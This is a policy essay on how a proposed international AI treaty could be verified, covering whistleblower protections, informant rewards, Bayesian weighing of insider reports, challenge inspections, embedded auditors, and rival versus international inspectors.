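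The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. They can report to their employer, to national authorities or to EU bodies, and in some cases to the public, for example when the danger is imminent. But the directive mainly concerns breaches of EU law, so it leaves part of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described. It also leaves classified information to national law, and the AI Act does not apply to military systems, so a secret government project would largely fall outside both laws.

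In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. They could report it within the company or to the federal government, including Congress. Employees who faced retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, according to *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The bill had not advanced by May 2026, but in June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

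Three broader AI bills followed in late 2026: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would have a new regulator oversee tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That comparison does not mention whistleblowers, and neither does the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made state rules against retaliation national, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

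| Rule | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article X (proposed treaty) | Anyone with material information, including officials and suppliers | Violations of the treaty; serious risks of human extinction | The treaty's technical body or any member state |
| SB 53 and California labor law (in force) | Employees; for catastrophic risks, only covered employees | Violations of law; catastrophic risks | Superiors and government agencies; for catastrophic risks, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
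| EU directive and AI Act (in force) | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies; sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former AI employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Superiors; the federal government, including Congress |

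Employers have some good reasons to want narrower rules. A report about a training run might reveal methods that the company spent heavily to develop, and a description of a security weakness would help a thief. Employees can misunderstand what they see, or hold a grudge. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that the people responsible for critical incidents are likely to make better-informed reports than other staff. Under a treaty, a false accusation could also start a dispute between nuclear powers.

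These reasons support limiting what people disclose, and to whom, more than limiting who may report. A confidential report to a small office with trained staff puts few secrets at risk, whoever makes it. A rule that covered only safety staff would exclude the electricians, suppliers and purchasing clerks who might be the only willing witnesses to a hidden data center. People who invent reports are already denied protection under the usual legal test, which requires that the employee had reasonable cause to believe the report.

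### Reporting to a foreign inspector

The domestic laws in the table were written for reports to an employer or to the employee's own authorities, and none mentions a foreign or international inspector. California's labor law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying whose. An employee could argue that this includes a treaty body, but a state labor law cannot stop a federal prosecution.

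Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to an international inspector. Under the Economic Espionage Act, anyone who takes a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. An American engineer who gave a Chinese inspector training code as proof of a secret run might fit this description, even if the engineer only wanted to see the treaty enforced. The engineer might also violate export law, which, as Scher and colleagues note, treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export that needs a license. If the project were classified, prosecutors could use the Espionage Act, which has heavier penalties.

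A Chinese engineer would be in at least as much danger. China's criminal law punishes supplying state secrets or intelligence to organizations abroad, in serious cases with life imprisonment. A 2023 revision of its counter-espionage law extended the definition of spying to cover other documents and data that bear on national security. Chinese insiders do sometimes speak out. AIWI describes an anonymous 2025 post on the code-sharing site GitHub, whose writer claimed to work at Huawei and accused a team there of copying rivals' AI models. But accusing a company of cheating is much less dangerous than telling foreign officials about a state project.

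A government may go to great lengths to punish someone who reveals a secret weapons program. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the country's secret weapons program. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court convicted him of treason and espionage. He served 18 years in prison, most of them in solitary confinement. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a violation of it, but the treaty would not have protected him if he had been.

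Members of an AI treaty would have to change these laws to protect informants. Article X would require this in effect, since it counts civil and criminal actions as retaliation. Each state could add the treaty's inspectors to the officials who may receive trade secrets, and its espionage and export laws could exempt reports that reveal no more than the inspectors need. A report that gives only an address and a date would be the easiest to exempt. The limits Baker and colleagues propose on what employees may disclose would therefore protect informants as well as secrets.

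Before relying on a state's promises, other members could check that it had passed such laws, but they would have more trouble checking how the state applied them. A government hiding a violation could charge an informant with an unrelated crime, or claim that the report had contained secrets beyond the violation and close the trial to the public.

### Paying for reports

Legal protection can at best keep informants from ending up worse off for reporting, while a reward can leave them better off. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case if the sanctions exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion, including $255 million to 47 people in the preceding twelve months.

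That is an average of about $5.4 million each, well over twice what Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. That much money would change the life of an electrician or a purchasing clerk. It might not persuade the most senior researchers, one of whom moved from Apple to Meta for tens of millions of dollars a year, according to AIWI's newsletter. Money would not help an informant in prison, so a state that wanted to use rewards would still need a way to get people out.

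Rewards need not discourage people from raising a problem at work first. About 75% of those who received SEC awards in 2021 had done so, according to figures AIWI cites. But if the government is behind the violation, a complaint to a manager could alert the security service before the verifier hears about it. A treaty program should therefore not require people to report internally before they can be paid, although some employers would like that requirement.

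Rewards already help to enforce MARPOL, an international convention that restricts pollution from ships. The US law that implements it lets courts give up to half of a fine to people whose information led to a conviction. In 2013 an engineer on a Princess Cruises ship reported to the British coastguard agency that the crew was secretly dumping oily waste at sea. British officials passed the evidence to the United States, where the company pleaded guilty and agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million. The engineer received about $1 million. This arrangement is close to what an AI verifier would want, since crew members can take evidence to inspectors in a foreign port. However, these cases are brought against shipping companies, so governments have little reason to treat a sailor who reports as a traitor.

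One objection to rewards is that they invite false claims. The SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, over 14,000 of them from two people. The other 10,000 or so still far outnumbered the 47 awards it made that year, though most of those awards were for tips from earlier years. The SEC pays only after a case succeeds, so an invented story earns nothing, but staff still have to spend time reading false tips.

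An AI verifier could likewise pay only when inspectors, chip records or satellite images had confirmed a report. It would need a fund for these rewards, because states that break treaties are not normally fined. Requiring confirmation would be unfair to some honest witnesses, who would take the risk of reporting chips but get no reward if the state moved them before inspectors arrived. The verifier could pay part of the reward when a report led to an inspection, but that would give people more reason to make false reports.

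Scher and colleagues also object that states may see rewards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries." Confirming a report does not answer this objection, because a government can regard even a true report as a betrayal. A better answer is that the government signed the agreement, so the informant is helping to enforce a promise it made. Payments would also look less like bribes from a rival's intelligence service if they came from a fund to which all members contribute and were set at the same rates everywhere. Even so, states may refuse to let officials collect rewards. The SEC pays people who live abroad but excludes employees of foreign governments. A similar rule here would exclude some of the people who knew the most about a state-run violation.

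## Checking a report: inspectors on site

A report from an insider should start an inquiry, because it is rarely strong enough to settle one. Suppose that a verifier puts the chance of a violation at 5%. It expects to receive a report 60% of the time if there is a violation, and 10% of the time if there is none. These figures are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, a report raises the chance of a violation to

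(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Such a report makes a violation almost five times as likely, but about three in four such reports would still be false alarms. Without a report, the chance of a violation falls only to 2.3%, because 40% of violations would go unreported.

A second report would raise the chance from 24% to about 65% if its author reached the same conclusion independently. Reports from two colleagues who heard the same rumor are only slightly stronger evidence than a report from one. These figures depend heavily on how often false reports arrive. If the false-report rate were 1% instead of 10%, a single report would raise the chance to 76%. A verifier therefore gains a lot by asking for details that a mistaken or malicious informant could not supply.

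An inspection can add much more evidence. Suppose that inspectors find a real violation 80% of the time and wrongly announce one in 1% of cases where there is none. If they announce a violation, the chance that there is one rises from 24% to 96%. If they find nothing, it falls to 6%, which is still slightly higher than before anyone reported a violation.

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, each more forceful than the last. The verifier could begin by asking the state for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those that some arms control treaties set up. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the verifier could temporarily check more chips, computing jobs and data centers in the suspicious area, and interview more staff. It could then ask for more intrusive access. Automated compliance tests might normally return only yes or no, but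 the two sides could agree to release more information, and eventually to let the verifier's staff read the code.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. This would be expensive and would not affect any cluster the verifier had not found. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a state could not build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. At a 24% chance of guilt, though, most of the penalized states would be innocent.

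### Inside a known developer

When a report concerns a company that has declared itself, inspectors can start by reviewing its code, auditing its documents and records of training runs, and speaking to staff, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The inspectors would check that the company runs only authorized code, has tested its models properly, and keeps the commitments in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. At the data center, they could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory and read logs of the chips' activity.

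Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest to code reviewers that someone had done forbidden research. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run above that threshold on site, and they could not take data or storage devices away.

According to Wasil and colleagues, a violator could use an unregistered organization, conceal code and hardware, or doctor the logs. Concealing code is especially easy, because a company can show inspectors a clean set of files and train its model with another. Reviewers could detect this by rerunning part of the declared training on computers they trust, to see whether it produces the declared model. An insider could also tell them which project to ask for. Neither method helps with an unregistered organization, so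 inspectors also need a right to visit places that the state has not declared.

### The inspection nobody requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

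The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The state may then take up to 108 hours to let inspectors past the site's perimeter. It could therefore have five days to prepare, although the team can check departing vehicles for part of that time.

The state must give enough access to establish the facts, but it may protect unrelated secrets. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. These measures work in a chemical plant, where a swab can reveal a nerve agent even if every computer is logged off. In an AI laboratory, most of the evidence is on the computers, so an AI treaty would need other ways to protect secrets, such as automated tests that examine code and report only the result.

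The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced in August 2001 that it had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States. But by 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a real one, which would begin with an accusation. By contrast, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 routine inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, which describes them as cooperative events.

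Syria is a strong counterexample to the optimistic explanation that the threat of a challenge deters violations and that states settle their remaining doubts by quieter means. It joined the convention in 2013 and had to declare all its chemical weapons. In May 2026, well over a year after the fall of the Assad government, an OPCW team found undeclared munitions there, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Other governments had long suspected Syria of cheating. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

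Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Russia was Syria's patron, but under the voting rule it could not have stopped an inspection by itself. A patron therefore probably protects a violator by discouraging states from making an accusation or by blocking punishment afterwards.

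Requesting an inspection is also risky for the accuser, which may have to reveal how it knows where to look. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it, even though inspectors in the example above would miss one real violation in five. A government can keep making an accusation as long as nobody tests it. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection.

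### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection without waiting for one state to accuse another. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The United States supplied satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993, Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, asked to inspect both sites.

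North Korea refused the inspection, saying the sites were military. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but put off the inspection for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Intelligence and sampling had told inspectors what to ask for and where, but the inspectors had no way to get in. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the IAEA can go to the Security Council without proving a violation. It can report that it was unable to verify compliance, and a refused inspection can be grounds for doing so. In practice, the agency seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of something serious.

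Refusing an inspection is also evidence of a violation, but not proof. If guilty states refused 90% of the time and innocent ones 20%, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation from 24% to 59%. Other states would then have to decide whether to act on odds only slightly better than even.

In 1997, after Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons at secret sites, the IAEA approved a model for additional agreements, called Additional Protocols, that give inspectors broader access. Where a state has accepted one, inspectors can visit nearly any location at 24 hours' notice, though the state may offer a neighboring location if it cannot provide access. Baker notes that these visits are politically much easier to request than special inspections and happen much more often. This suggests that inspectors would use a right to visit undeclared sites if nobody had to make a formal accusation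 first.

### Who could block an AI inspection

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but change most of the details. The web version of their draft, from If Anyone Builds It, differs mainly in how the council votes.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object | Every council member must approve | A majority of the council must approve |
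| Time to access | Up to five days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff | A team that both sides approve | Agency officials whom both sides approve |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each country | 20 in each country |

The consensus requirement is a serious flaw. The draft's articles on the council, inspections and disputes do not bar the accused state from voting, so the United States and China, the council's first two members, could each veto any inspection on their own soil and protect their allies in the same way. The web version's majority rule would help only on a larger council, since a majority of a two-member council is both members.

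The negotiators could copy the convention and exclude the accused country from the decision. On a two-member council, its rival would then decide alone. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, offers some precedent because it allowed 18 inspections a year, but only at declared sites. A right to enter any building in a rival's country 20 times a year would be far more useful to spies, and neither government is likely to grant it. It seems more promising to add neutral members to the council, or to let an inspection go ahead unless most members object.

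A state that vetoed an inspection would still run a risk, because the draft lets other states respond to credible evidence of forbidden AI development with "protective actions", which as a last resort include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. An innocent state would therefore have a strong reason to admit inspectors before suspicion led to such actions, though a guilty one might use its veto anyway and bet that nobody would attack a nuclear power.

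Access within 24 hours is fast by the convention's standards, and officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. This would work well against a hidden data center. At eight chips per server, ten thousand H100 chips fill 1,250 servers, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a day. Even three servers, enough to exceed the draft's limit for unmonitored chips, would need a vehicle. But 24 hours is far too slow to catch forbidden research, because a team can delete its code or send it elsewhere over a network in minutes. Inspectors would have to rely on what remains after deletion, including backups, gaps in the logs and the staff's memories.

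Both sides must also approve the inspectors, which gives the accused another chance to delay. The draft reduces this problem by having the treaty's technical body keep lists of approved inspectors. It should add a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot reject anyone on the team once it has received notice of an inspection.

The limit of 20 visits would force the verifier to choose among reports. If it watched 160 organizations in one country, each with the odds in the example above, it would receive about 20 reports, 15 of them false. Investigating every one would use up the year's quota and reveal to the state that each inspection followed a report. Mixing in sites chosen at random would help conceal informants, but each random visit would leave one fewer for following up a report.

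### Auditors who stay

A verifier can avoid giving advance notice of inspections by keeping its inspectors at the site. Article IX of the draft would embed auditors from the United States and China in selected high-risk organizations. These include former AI research organizations and projects that outsiders would find hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

The best-known precedent comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked that no banned missile left the gates. According to Baker, anything large enough to contain one had to leave through a monitored exit, where inspectors could measure it and, if necessary,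 X-ray it. The inspectors did not enter the factory. New START dropped the arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

The inspectors at Votkinsk could stay outside the plant because missiles had to leave by truck. An AI model can be sent out over a network cable, so auditors would learn little at the gate and would have to work inside, where they could also see trade secrets. Domestic regulators already work inside the facilities they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but they work for the plant's own government. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier AI labs. Evaluators under a national law would give companies practice in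 working beside outsiders, but they would not reassure a foreign rival.

An auditor who has spent a year in an organization knows which teams exist and how much computing they normally use, and is more likely than a visitor with a day's access to notice when six engineers stop coming to meetings. Staff could also raise a concern with the auditor in ordinary conversation, although colleagues might see them doing it. But auditors may grow friendly with the people they watch, and they see only the organizations that host them. Embedded auditors therefore cannot replace challenge inspections, which could deter a state from moving forbidden work elsewhere.

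Good auditors would be hard to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Competitors would also want to hire an auditor who had learned a company's methods, so the verifier would need to pay much more than existing agencies do and restrict where auditors can work after they leave.

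### Rivals or an international body

The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a rival government, while OPCW inspectors work for an international organization. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the members inspected each other under 53% of mechanisms, and an international body inspected under the rest.

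International bodies have a larger role when someone suspects a violation. They run 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. About 43% of their mechanisms involve challenges, compared with 5% of those run by the parties themselves. International inspectors also tend to get access to wider areas, while rivals examine particular items in more depth. These numbers are small, and they count kinds of mechanism rather than actual inspections, so a challenge procedure is included even if it is never used.

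A rival government checking an insider's report has a stronger motive than an international body to find a violation, and it has an intelligence service to help, but third countries may dismiss what it announces. They are more likely to believe an international body. Baker suggests that the IAEA investigates sites that national intelligence agencies already know about because its findings can persuade states that would not trust those agencies.

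The draft by Scher and colleagues would have rivals do much of the inspecting, with American and Chinese officials approving training runs, conducting interviews and serving as embedded auditors. This suits an agreement between two powers that distrust each other. Chennery and colleagues also recommend bilateral arrangements for now, with governments overseeing labs, while states prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would create a new international organization for a treaty with many members. They would also let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation.

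Automatic triggers would remove the obstacle that may have kept the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure unused, but they work only where somebody already monitors the computing. For hidden sites, the treaty could let the inspectorate act on insiders' reports that met a fixed standard, such as a location and two independent sources. In the example, two independent reports put the chance of a violation at about 65%, which would justify a visit. But the inspectorate could not act on a single witness's report under this standard, and a well-compartmentalized project may never produce a second witness.
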